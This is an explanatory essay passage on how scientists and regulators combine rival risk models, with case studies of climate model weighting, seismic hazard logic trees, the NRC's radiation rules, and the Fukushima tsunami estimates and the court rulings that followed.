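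### One climate model, one vote

Climate scientists can't check their projections for 2100 against what happens, so they have to judge the models on other evidence. Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose sixth phase is CMIP6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to base its best estimates mainly on the average and spread of these models. Critics call this "model democracy" because every model counts equally.

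However, climate models are not independent. Modelling centres share code and ideas, and some submit several versions of one model, so weighting models equally creates the same problem with duplicates as weighting theories equally.

In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues published a formula that takes account of both performance and independence. Each model's weight is proportional to

e^(−D²/a²) ÷ (1 + Σ e^(−S²/b²))

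D is the distance between the model's results and the observations, and S is its distance from another model's results. The sum covers all the other models. The setting a controls how quickly a model loses weight as D grows, and b controls how similar two models must be to count as near-duplicates.

Suppose we apply the formula to the ten theories, which all fit the evidence equally well. If the nine benign theories were identical and the dissenter very different from them, each benign theory would have a ninth of the dissenter's weight. The average probability of harm would then be 30%, the same as when each family of theories had half the weight. But the formula measures how similar the results are and ignores how the models were made, so two teams that independently reached the same correct answer would each lose weight as duplicates.

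#### Models that warm too fast

The disagreement about equal weights became more pressing with CMIP6. Zeke Hausfather, quoted in Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem*, says that about 20% of its models warm by 5°C or more when carbon dioxide concentration doubles. Weighting the models equally would imply about a 20% chance of such strong warming, although nobody chose the models to represent probabilities.

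The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science, part of its sixth assessment, stopped treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. According to ISIMIP's *Too Hot To Be True* (2022), a presentation for climate-impact researchers, the IPCC used evidence about past climates, observed temperatures, ocean heat and physical processes to judge that the models projecting the most warming were likely to be too hot. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, said the report had "finally buried" model democracy, the practice of giving every model equal weight. It also said that not all CMIP6 models run hot and that the very sensitive ones had not affected the report's projections.

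In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and his co-authors urged other researchers to follow the IPCC. They later suggested a simple screen, described in *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, in which researchers would drop any model whose *transient climate response* is outside the range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. This response is how much the model's world has warmed by the time slowly rising carbon dioxide has doubled.

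This is a plausible set with a strict cutoff. The IPCC gives that range a probability of 66%, so the chance that the true value lies outside it could be up to one in three. The screen would be a poor basis for a worst-case bound, and its proposers don't intend it as one. In their Carbon Brief guest post, *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, they recommend using models that agree with the IPCC's assessment to study likely outcomes, and more sensitive models to study unlikely but severe ones. Researchers can then give the hot models little influence on the best estimate and still consider what would happen if those models were right.

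Weighting models by their fit to observations doesn't always lower the projections. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) gives less weight to models that run warmer than the historical record, yet its weighted projections are higher than the unweighted CMIP6 average. A model's past temperatures don't fully determine how much warming it projects, so the result can depend on which observations researchers use.

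*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that equal weighting of climate models, known as "model democracy", persists despite growing evidence that it isn't the best approach. Weighting models by performance and independence has shown promise for specific uses, but there is still no consensus on how to use present-day observations to narrow future projections more broadly. Projections of rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extreme weather are particularly difficult to narrow. This is a serious gap for estimates of harm, because floods, droughts and heatwaves cause much of the damage.

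### Why these records say little about rare harm

Most of these comparisons score ordinary outcomes, such as next year's growth or the number of contaminated samples. A theory can predict these well and still be wrong about a disaster. In the standard version of Cooke's model, the highest value experts give is one they expect the truth to exceed 5% of the time, so the score doesn't test their beliefs about a 1-in-1,000 event.

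Testing experts directly on rare events would take a very long record. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 independent accidents a 0.1% chance when the real chance is 1%. There is an 82% probability that none of the accidents happens, and the expert would then appear to have been right. It would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

Common measures of accuracy can also give better scores to theories that underestimate a rare harm. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% is ten times too low and a forecast of 5% is five times too high. But the 0.1% forecast has the lower expected squared error, because it is closer in percentage points. That ranking makes little sense if missing a disaster is far worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues cite work by Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly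 on whether errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Weights that minimise squared error may therefore be wrong for preventing harm.

Performance weights can still help a minority that has predicted relevant evidence well. But if the evidence has nothing to do with the disputed harm, the minority could gain or lose weight for reasons unrelated to whether its warning is correct.

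None of these comparisons tests a worst-case bound. A test would require a set of past cases in which a minority predicted serious harm, including cases where no harm followed. Such a set would be hard to assemble because inquiries after disasters record who gave a warning, while many false alarms leave no comparable record.

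## How regulators combine rival hazard models

Regulators sometimes have to act when the available evidence can't show which theory is right. Finding out which model of a site's earthquakes is correct would mean waiting 100,000 years, and a small dose of radiation may change cancer rates too little to measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a weighted average of rival models for earthquakes and a single cautious model as its default for radiation.

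### A logic tree for earthquakes

The designers of a nuclear power station need to know how often the ground at the site will shake harder than a given level. Experts may disagree about where earthquakes can start, how often they happen and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. In 1984, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed using a *logic tree* to organise these disagreements. Each fork is a question, and each branch leaving it is a possible answer with a weight. A complete path through the tree is one rival model of the hazard, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path.

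Suppose a tree has two forks. Experts give a 10% weight to there being an active fault near the site and 90% to there being none. They also give a 60% weight to shaking that fades quickly with distance and 40% to shaking that fades slowly. For each path, the table gives invented figures for the expected number of times in a million years that shaking exceeds 0.1g and 0.5g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

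| Path | Weight | Above 0.1g | Above 0.5g |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nearby fault, fades quickly | 54% | 1,000 | 1 |
| No nearby fault, fades slowly | 36% | 1,500 | 4 |
| Nearby fault, fades quickly | 6% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Nearby fault, fades slowly | 4% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Weighted mean | | 1,320 | 20 |

The mean is ordinary plausibility weighting. The paths with a nearby fault have 10% of the weight. They contribute 18% of the mean for moderate shaking (240 of the 1,320) and 90% for strong shaking (18 of the 20). The models give roughly similar figures for moderate shaking because earthquakes of many sizes and distances can cause it. Their figures for strong shaking differ by a factor of 300, so the highest ones dominate the average.

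Now suppose the station can withstand 0.5g, and the regulator accepts stronger shaking at most 10 times in a million years, or a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. The station fails on the mean of 20. It would pass on the median, which is 1, and even on the 84th percentile, which is 4. (The 84th percentile is the lowest figure that paths with at least 84% of the weight don't exceed.)

Unlike in the committee problem, a minority of models can largely determine the average here. Safety limits for nuclear plants are so low that the average usually exceeds them if a model with substantial weight gives a much higher probability. At a limit of 1 in 100,000, models with a combined weight of 10% are enough to fail the design if their estimates are above 1 in 10,000.

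The result is then very sensitive to the minority's weight. If the experts cut the weight of the nearby fault from 10% to 1%, the mean falls from 20 to 4 and the station passes.

### The mean or a percentile

In 2005, seismologists published opposing views on whether to use the mean hazard or a percentile. McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that if a decision needs a single number, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. They said this agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson also defended the mean, while Abrahamson and Bommer described the hazard using percentiles.

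Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), explain the disagreement with two boys who toss biased coins. Tim has two coins, with a 40% and a 30% chance of heads. Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before each toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

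Rival earthquake models are like the second case, because the same model is the right one every year. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore reject the claim that the mean hazard is the true hazard. They treat the branches as a sample of what scientists could reasonably believe and use it to estimate a distribution for the true frequency. They also warn that testing only the mean against observations can lead people to reject reliable models.

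This is a good argument for reporting the whole distribution, but it doesn't show that the mean is the wrong basis for a single decision. Someone who trusts the weights and bets once on the unknown coin should still give heads a 54% chance. The mean misleads when people treat repeated outcomes as independent, as with the action repeated 25 times. For a regulator with many plants, the outcomes are not independent, because one mistaken model of how shaking fades could leave every plant weaker than intended.

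Treating the weights as probabilities also requires saying what they are probabilities of, since few seismologists believe that any branch is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that this is an obstacle only if one takes a branch to represent a model as "true". Marzocchi and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to read the weight as the probability that the model is the one that should be used. The weights then add up properly, but this does not guarantee that the resulting mean is close to the real hazard, because the best model on the tree may still be a poor one.

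#### Problems with percentiles

A percentile limits the influence of extreme branches, but only until their weight passes a cutoff. At 0.5g in the example, the 84th percentile is 4 when the nearby fault has a weight of 10%. If the weight rises to 20%, the percentile jumps to 100, while the mean less than doubles. A designer who uses the 84th percentile can ignore the nearby fault until its weight passes 16%.

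A percentile cutoff leaves out the models that predict the most hazard, even if each of them is as plausible as the others, whereas the α-set of plausible theories excludes theories because they have little weight, whatever harm they predict.

According to a review by the US National Academies, another weakness of percentiles is that they depend on how analysts choose to represent their ignorance. Analysts could treat earthquakes as random events anywhere in a region or model a set of faults whose positions and properties are uncertain. If they know little about the faults, the mean hazard is about the same either way, but the percentiles are much further apart in the model with faults.

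For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that causes dangerous shaking once in 10,000 years, and a 90% chance of no danger. If the analyst gives each possibility its own branch, the mean annual probability of dangerous shaking is 1 in 100,000 and the 84th percentile is zero. If the analyst describes the same beliefs as a single random source, there is only one branch, so the mean and every percentile are 1 in 100,000. A regulator who uses the 84th percentile would therefore make different decisions about two descriptions of the same beliefs.

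#### How much the mean depends on its extremes

Using the mean also poses a problem, because teams can disagree about how wide the range of models should be. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, separately assessed nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. They ranked the sites similarly, but the National Academies review reports that Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher.

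According to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026), Cornell found in 1992 that the two teams' medians were broadly similar and that Livermore's means were higher because its range was wider. The National Academies review shows that the medians also differed at some sites, so the wider range may not fully explain the higher means. Cornell's remedy was to multiply the median by a mean-to-median ratio taken from studies with better-constrained uncertainty. The dispute also led a committee of specialists to write guidelines in 1997 on how expert teams should represent their uncertainty.

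Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty assessments, nearly all for nuclear facilities. The Livermore study of one site in Georgia had about twice the average uncertainty. At a return period of 10,000 years, its spread implies that the 84th-percentile estimate of shaking is about 6 to 11 times the 16th-percentile estimate, depending on the measure of shaking. For most studies the factor is about 2 to 3. Uncertainty wasn't consistently higher or lower in studies that followed the guidelines, but it varied less from study to study.

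They also found that the mean is usually close to the median for fairly common shaking but can reach about the 84th percentile for very rare shaking, even though the spread between the percentiles stays about the same. This is because the frequency of shaking falls more steeply at higher strengths, so a given disagreement about strength leads to a larger disagreement about frequency.

Suppose the models' estimates of shaking follow a lognormal distribution and the 84th percentile is 2.7 times the 16th, which is typical. The mean is then at about the 65th percentile where doubling the shaking makes it about three times rarer, and at about the 81st where doubling makes it eleven times rarer.

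In most of the thirty studies, designing to the mean instead of the median requires up to 1.5 times as much strength, and typically about 1.2 times. A factor of 1.5 in strength corresponds to a mean frequency about 2 to 4 times the median, so the factor of 20 in the small tree would be exceptional. But in a few studies the required strength rises much more, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas say the ratio is very sensitive to outlying branches.

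#### What US guidance asks for

An older NRC guide based its reference probability on 29 sites. For each site, the analysts took the median estimate of how likely the shaking was to exceed the level the plant was designed for. The reference probability was the median of those 29 figures.

The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) describes an alternative method based on the mean. Its target is a mean probability of 1 in 100,000 a year that important structures begin to deform permanently, which happens before they fail. For the central and eastern United States, analysts must include credible alternative models of earthquake sources on a decision tree and weight them by the latest information and the relative confidence in each. The NRC's staff will accept this method, but a company can propose another. NRC regulations separately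 require analysts to address the uncertainty, and to design for peak shaking of at least 0.1g whatever the models predict.

US nuclear guidance therefore favours the position of McGuire, Cornell and Toro, though it may soon change in other ways. In 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed revising the siting rules, and an NRC document from July mentions a draft guide on ground motion with requirements graded by site type.

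### A cautious default for radiation

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, but scientists disagree about what small doses do. The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Halving the dose therefore halves the added risk, and no dose is completely safe.

Rivals to the straight-line model of dose and risk include a threshold model, which predicts no added risk below a certain dose, and *hormesis*, the idea that small doses are beneficial. A milder alternative keeps the straight line but makes it less steep at low doses by dividing the slope by a *dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor*.

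The table compares them using round figures. It assumes that, at high doses, 100 rem adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. (The rem is a unit of dose that accounts for the different effects of different kinds of radiation.) The threshold is 1 rem, and above it the risk rises at the same rate as under LNT.

| Model | Added risk at 10 rem | Added risk at 1 rem |
|---|---|---|
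| LNT | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Half the slope at low doses | 0.25 points | 0.025 points |
| Threshold at 1 rem | 0.45 points | None |
| Hormesis | Depends on where the benefit ends | Below zero |

These small differences can matter when many people are exposed. The US limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem a year. If a million people each received that dose once, LNT would predict 50 extra deaths with these figures, while the threshold model would predict none.

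#### Why cancer studies can't choose between the models

David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, says in WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background". About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, and the NRC cites an estimate that 20% of the US population will die of solid cancers, which exclude blood cancers such as leukaemia.

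If the background rate is 20%, a study needs about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.5 percentage points. To detect an increase of 0.05 points, it needs about 10 million people in each group. Every tenfold reduction in dose requires a hundred times as many people.

Even a study of that size could give the wrong answer. If the exposed people smoked slightly more, and this raised their risk by 0.1 percentage points, the effect of the extra smoking would be twice that of a 1-rem dose under LNT. Adding more people would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise but wouldn't separate the two causes.

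The best-known data come from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations many regulators follow, finds that the survivors' risk of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to roughly 10 rem. Below that, random variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The ICRP considers it generally impossible to tell from epidemiology alone whether doses of a few rem or less add any risk.

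The biological evidence is also inconclusive. Cells can repair damaged DNA and adapt to low doses, which could make the true risk lower than a straight line predicts. But NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely, because it would require either completely effective repair or radiation tracks that are individually harmless. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The annual limit for workers is 5 rem, so even a model with a 1 rem threshold would predict some harm to a worker who received the full limit.

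#### Why the NRC chose LNT

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it said it was not firmly established that very low doses have effects, or that any such effects are proportional to dose. It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. This policy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that small doses are safe.

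The choice follows the reasoning behind a worst-case bound, but LNT isn't the most pessimistic model possible. A curve that rises steeply at low doses and then flattens could fit the same high-dose data and predict more harm from small doses. Regulators can also use LNT and still allow some doses. The NRC set the 1991 limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. In terms of the ten-theory example, it calculated harm using one cautious theory and applied a refusal threshold above zero.

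The NRC didn't adopt every cautious recommendation. The ICRP proposed reducing the dose limit for workers to an average of 2 rem a year over five years, with no more than 5 rem in any single year, but the NRC kept its annual limit of 5 rem.

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, largely on the grounds of hormesis. They asked it to double the limit for workers to 10 rem a year, raise the public's limit a hundredfold to the same level, and end the lower limits that protect pregnant women and children. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, finding no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation protection. It noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported using hormesis for this purpose.

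### The cost of caution below the limit

Radiation rules also require companies to reduce doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can, a principle known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). If LNT is true, every reduction prevents some harm, but if there is a threshold, reductions below it prevent none.

The NRC now argues that its use of ALARA has become too cautious. Its July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, says people have come to expect any available reduction in dose, whether or not it is reasonable. Companies also differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend well above the NRC's own benchmark. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares the principle to setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and then also requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable.

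Caution about radiation can also lead people to choose a more harmful alternative. In 1977 the ICRP advised great caution in using LNT estimates to choose between practices, because the real risk at low doses might be lower than these deliberately cautious estimates. Before rejecting a nuclear plant because of a worst-case estimate, a country should compare that estimate with the harm from whatever would supply the electricity instead. The NRC similarly suggests that ALARA may do more harm to society than the very low doses it prevents, by discouraging nuclear energy and other uses of the technology.

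This argument is plausible, but the savings are small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that industry would save $9.53 million a year and regulators a little under $1 million. The United States has about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, so even if all the industry savings went to reactors, they would save about 10 cents a year per kilowatt. The NRC says it couldn't quantify some benefits, and Nieh expects the main gains to come from new reactor designs. He doesn't expect existing reactors to change much, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

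Critics reply that the rule already has a test of reasonableness. The NRC said so in 2021, explaining that compliance didn't require companies to achieve the lowest possible dose or use every possible method. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WXXI News that dropping ALARA would remove companies' incentive to keep the practices that protect workers and the public. Katy Huff, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argues in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* that weakening the rules without new evidence won't speed up nuclear energy, and that the commissioners need better data first.

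Doubt about the linear no-threshold (LNT) model doesn't by itself make small doses safe to ignore. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to LNT and to a model with a threshold of 1 rem. Below 1 rem, the average predicted risk is half the LNT risk and still proportional to dose. The analyst should therefore still spend money to avoid doses below 1 rem, but half as much per rem as someone who is certain of LNT. Only a theory in which small doses are beneficial could bring the average down to zero, and it would need enough weight to cancel the harm that LNT predicts.

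#### The review ordered in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the proposal would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

The NRC proposes to keep the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It also rejected a system that relies entirely on fixed limits and treats every dose below them as safe, since there is no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. But it would replace ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach", in which companies must take more protective measures as doses pass set levels below the limit.

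The basic limits would remain at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, with more exceptions. Some workers could exceed the annual limit if their doses stayed within limits over several years. Companies could also apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Existing radiation programmes would still comply, so companies could keep their current precautions.

The NRC has therefore kept its theory of harm but proposes to require less action based on it. The proposal changes how much risk the agency considers worth reducing, and doesn't depend on a new finding about small doses. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the agency confirmed the science behind LNT while weakening the protections based on it.

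Public comments closed on 31 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that speakers at a meeting expected final rules in November. WXXI News said the change could take effect early in 2027. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, has already removed ALARA from its rules.

### What happens to a minority theory

Of the ten theories from earlier, nine give a 0.1% chance of harm and the dissenter gives 60%. The table uses them to compare the three practices, showing the estimate a regulator would use at different weights for the dissenter.

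| Practice | Dissenter's weight 1% | Weight 10% | Weight 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight it (mean) | 0.7% | 6.09% | 12.1% |
| Cut it off (84th percentile) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Adopt it as the default | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With a mean, every change in the dissenter's weight changes the estimate, so the experts' judgement of that weight is very important. Such judgements have usually been tested less than the scores in Cooke's method for weighting experts. With a percentile, the exact weight matters only near the cutoff, but even a large minority can have no effect on the estimate. With a default, the weight doesn't matter once the regulator has chosen the theory.

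A default therefore needs a rule for which theories qualify. The NRC adopted LNT because it had wide scientific support, not because a few dissenters found low doses alarming, and the burden of proof has fallen on those who argue for theories predicting less harm.

None of these practices accounts for a model left off the list. Ake, of the NRC's staff, warns that failing to capture the uncertainty in the inputs to an earthquake assessment can bias even the mean. In the small tree, leaving out the nearby fault would reduce the mean frequency of shaking above 0.5g from 20 to about 2 in a million years, and the station would then pass on every measure, including the worst case.

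## The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

In 2002, two groups of Japanese experts published incompatible accounts of the tsunami hazard off Fukushima. According to one, tsunami waves at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station would be less than 6 metres high. In 2008, the station's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), learned that the other implied waves of more than 15 metres. TEPCO had built no defences against waves that high when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

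### Two theories of one trench

The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level and the seawater pumps stood at 4 metres, according to a ruling of 17 June 2022 in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022). The original licences assumed a high-water level of 3.122 metres, the highest observed at one port during the Chilean tsunami of 1960, according to a court text reproduced by Japan's education ministry, MEXT (2026).

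The first theory comes from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published in February 2002. An analyst picks the past tsunami that would affect the site most and models an earthquake fault that could have left its high-water marks. The analyst then varies the model's settings many times and designs for the worst result. The method allows for uncertainty about the size of a known earthquake, but much less for uncertainty about where the next one will start. The society placed no tsunami source along the trench off Fukushima. Its method gave a water level of 5.6 metres, which was also the height of the pump motors. According to the court text, the motors would fail within about a minute if seawater reached them.

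The second theory came five months later from the government's Earthquake Research Committee. It concerned *tsunami earthquakes*, in which a fault slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking but the tsunami is large. The committee counted three near the Japan Trench since the 17th century. The 1611 and 1896 earthquakes were in the north, off Sanriku, and the 1677 earthquake was in the south, off Boso. None was off Fukushima, which lies between them. But the ocean plate sinks at a similar angle and depth all along the trench, so the committee concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere along it. It estimated a chance of about 20% that one would occur somewhere in the zone within 30 years.

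Three earthquakes in four centuries are too few to show whether the gap off Fukushima was permanent or due to chance. Suppose the zone consists of four equal stretches and each earthquake was equally likely to hit any of them. The chance that all three would miss Fukushima would be (3/4)³, or 42%. If such earthquakes never happen off Fukushima, the chance is 100%. The gap is therefore only 2.4 times as likely if the committee's theory is wrong as it is if the theory is right. If the two theories started with equal weights, the committee's would keep a weight of about 30%.

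Some researchers doubted the committee because they thought tsunami earthquakes needed particular conditions on the sea floor, such as a wedge of sediment that is missing in the southern part of the trench. But the 1992 Nicaragua earthquake happened without such a wedge. In August 2002, a critic wrote to the committee's chair that this assessment was far less certain than earlier ones and that the committee should say so. The critic also wanted the national hazard maps to leave unknown things unknown. According to another court text from MEXT (2026), the chair replied that the committee was aware of the problem and would consider how to handle it. In March 2003, the committee graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low".

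### The 2008 trial calculation

When the nuclear regulator asked about the new assessment in August 2002, TEPCO replied that there was no record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. It later said it would use probabilities to account for the possibility of one, and the regulator accepted this.

In 2006, new guidance required plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during their operating life, even an extremely rare one. TEPCO then had an affiliated company run a trial calculation of what the committee's theory would mean for the plant. The company moved a model of the 1896 earthquake to the trench off Fukushima, following the committee's theory, and varied the model's settings using the method from the engineering society's rival theory.

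TEPCO received the result around April 2008. The estimated maximum tsunami height was 15.707 metres, at the south-east of the site. On the east side, the water would stay below the 10-metre ground level. Near Unit 4, the flooding would be 2 to 2.6 metres deep.

TEPCO studied possible defences but stopped before finishing. It decided to commission research on the committee's assessment from the engineering society rather than take immediate measures. TEPCO describes the calculation as a trial made for reference in an internal investigation. Its former executives later argued in court that the risk was unpredictable and the studies behind it weren't credible, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. TEPCO didn't report the result to the regulator until shortly before the disaster.

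### Weights from a questionnaire

The engineering society was already developing a way to weight the rival theories. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, by Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, describes a logic tree for Japanese coasts, with weights from a survey of tsunami and earthquake experts. In the survey form, *ロジックツリー重みづけ案 調査票*, JSCE asked experts to divide a total weight of 1 among the options in their own field and to give reasons if they favoured one. In fiscal 2004, 35 of the 36 experts replied. In a second survey, in fiscal 2008, 34 of 39 experts replied, but each question received only 10 to 28 answers, according to JSCE's *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014).

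Both surveys counted each seismologist's answer four times. If five seismologists gave a theory 80% and twenty engineers gave it 20%, this weighting would raise the average from 32% to 50%. Most of the people surveyed belonged to the society's tsunami subcommittee, whose members included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies.

In 2008 the society also rounded the weights to multiples of 5%, using a method that some parliaments use to allocate seats. With two options, this method gives a theory no weight if its share is below about 4.8%. The society rounded them to avoid arbitrary decisions about fractions, but the rounding also works as a low plausibility cutoff.

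TEPCO used the probabilistic method while it was still under development, to test whether it was workable. JSCE's *確率論的津波ハザード解析の方法* (2011) explains that the society compiled its full report in March 2009 but released it only in September 2011.

### What the three rules would have advised

Combining the two theories means averaging the probability of harm from running the plant without better protection, rather than the two wave heights. A wall built to the average height, about 10.7 metres, would be far too high under one theory and about 5 metres too low under the other.

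A 20% chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench in 30 years is about 1 in 134 a year. If a quarter of those earthquakes would flood the plant, the committee's theory implies a flood about once in 540 years. The engineering society's method gave no probability, so we can assume its theory implies no chance of a flood. One possible refusal threshold is the international safety objective that Justice Mamoru Miura cited in the 2022 ruling, under which severe core damage at an existing reactor should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years.

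For plausibility weighting, the table uses the 30% weight from the historical gap. The last two columns show whether the operator should add protection or shut down, depending on how often a flood would damage a reactor core.

| Rule | Yearly chance of a flood | Every flood damages a core | One flood in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 in 1,100 | Act | Don't act |
| Plausibility weighting (30%) | 1 in 1,800 | Act | Don't act |
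| Worst-case bound | 1 in 540 | Act | Act |

If every flood damages a core, a weight of only 5.4% on the committee's theory is enough to require action, so averaging the theories would have been sufficient without a worst-case rule. If one flood in ten damages a core, the required weight rises to 54%. Equal weighting then falls just short of requiring action, with core damage about once in 11,000 years. However, the safety objective covers all causes, and tsunamis alone would account for nearly all the risk it allows.

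The dispute could therefore depend as much on the state of the plant as on the size of the tsunami. Miura thought it obvious that a flood during a loss of outside power would probably cause a similar accident. Justice Koichi Kusano examined each reactor and concluded that the tsunami calculated in 2008 would probably not have caused such an accident. He reasoned that the weaker earthquake would have left outside power working and that little water would have reached some of the equipment. But his argument relies partly on luck, as he acknowledged with some horror. Nobody could have counted in 2008 on Unit 4's fuel being out of the reactor or on Unit 3 drawing power through Unit 2, as was the case on the day of the disaster.

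TEPCO followed none of the three rules when it decided to commission research. It kept using one theory until someone could show that the other deserved more attention. Waiting can be reasonable if it is brief and the research might settle the question. Even under the committee's theory, the chance of a flood in the next three years was only about 0.6%. But the same argument for waiting would have applied every year since 2002, and TEPCO could have made emergency equipment watertight in the meantime.

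### The wave that came

In March 2011, the area near the main buildings flooded to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. The ground there was 10 metres above sea level, so the water reached about 15.5 metres, almost the same as the 15.7 metres calculated in 2008. The match is misleading because the calculation had water entering from the south-east and reaching a depth of at most about 2.6 metres near the main buildings. In 2011, water also came over the east side and was about twice as deep.

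Neither theory had predicted the earthquake. Several sources ruptured together over an area about 450 km long and 200 km wide. The committee had expected a *tsunami magnitude* (a measure of an earthquake's size based on its tsunami) of about 8.2, but the actual value was 9.1. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno put the earthquake's energy at more than 20 times that of the expected one. The list of theories did not include the true one, but researchers had been finding traces of a large tsunami that struck in 869, and this evidence could have led to a better theory.

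The worst-case rule would still have advised action, but the warning was about a different earthquake from the one that struck, so it didn't show which precautions would work. The Supreme Court's majority thought the most likely precaution was a seawall designed for the wave estimated in 2008. That wall would have protected mainly the south-east side, so the water would probably still have got in.

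Miura disagreed, arguing that the 2008 result was close enough to 10 metres on the east side that a wall with a proper safety margin should have covered that side too. Building the wall would have taken years, so he thought TEPCO should also have made the emergency power systems watertight, which would have been quicker. The buildings had kept out some of the water even with almost no such protection. Kanno replied that before the accident, experts didn't regard watertight buildings as a reliable defence.

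A wall has to be high enough and in the right place, whereas watertight equipment can help wherever the water comes from, and shutting down the reactors early enough would have left much less heat to remove. When the list of theories may be incomplete, precautions that depend less on the details of any one theory have an advantage that none of the three rules measures.

### Was the higher estimate reliable enough?

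The Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable, because ordering TEPCO to act probably wouldn't have prevented the accident. The majority called the 2008 calculation reasonable but didn't decide whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require action. High courts had found the state responsible in three of the four cases before the Supreme Court, according to *News Watch*, a newsletter from the anti-nuclear group CNIC.

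In assessing reliability, Miura thought the committee had followed a sound procedure and considered the objections. Its low confidence grades reflected a lack of data, which he considered normal for rare earthquakes. He argued that the law aimed to prevent even extremely rare disasters, so regulators couldn't wait for an established view.

A month later, the Tokyo District Court (2022) ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that operators must prevent a nuclear accident even if the possibility is remote.

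The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on 6 June 2025. The presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, Nuclear Engineering International reported. But the court held that the predictions weren't "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*. The shareholders said they would appeal. In a separate criminal case, the High Court had upheld the acquittal of three former executives, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*.

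These judges mostly disagreed about whether the committee's theory belonged in the plausible set. Miura and the District Court accepted weaker evidence because the possible harm was so great. The High Court wanted stronger evidence before it would hold executives personally liable for not acting. A court can reasonably require more evidence to punish someone than an engineer needs to protect a plant, so the 2025 ruling doesn't show that TEPCO's decision was good.

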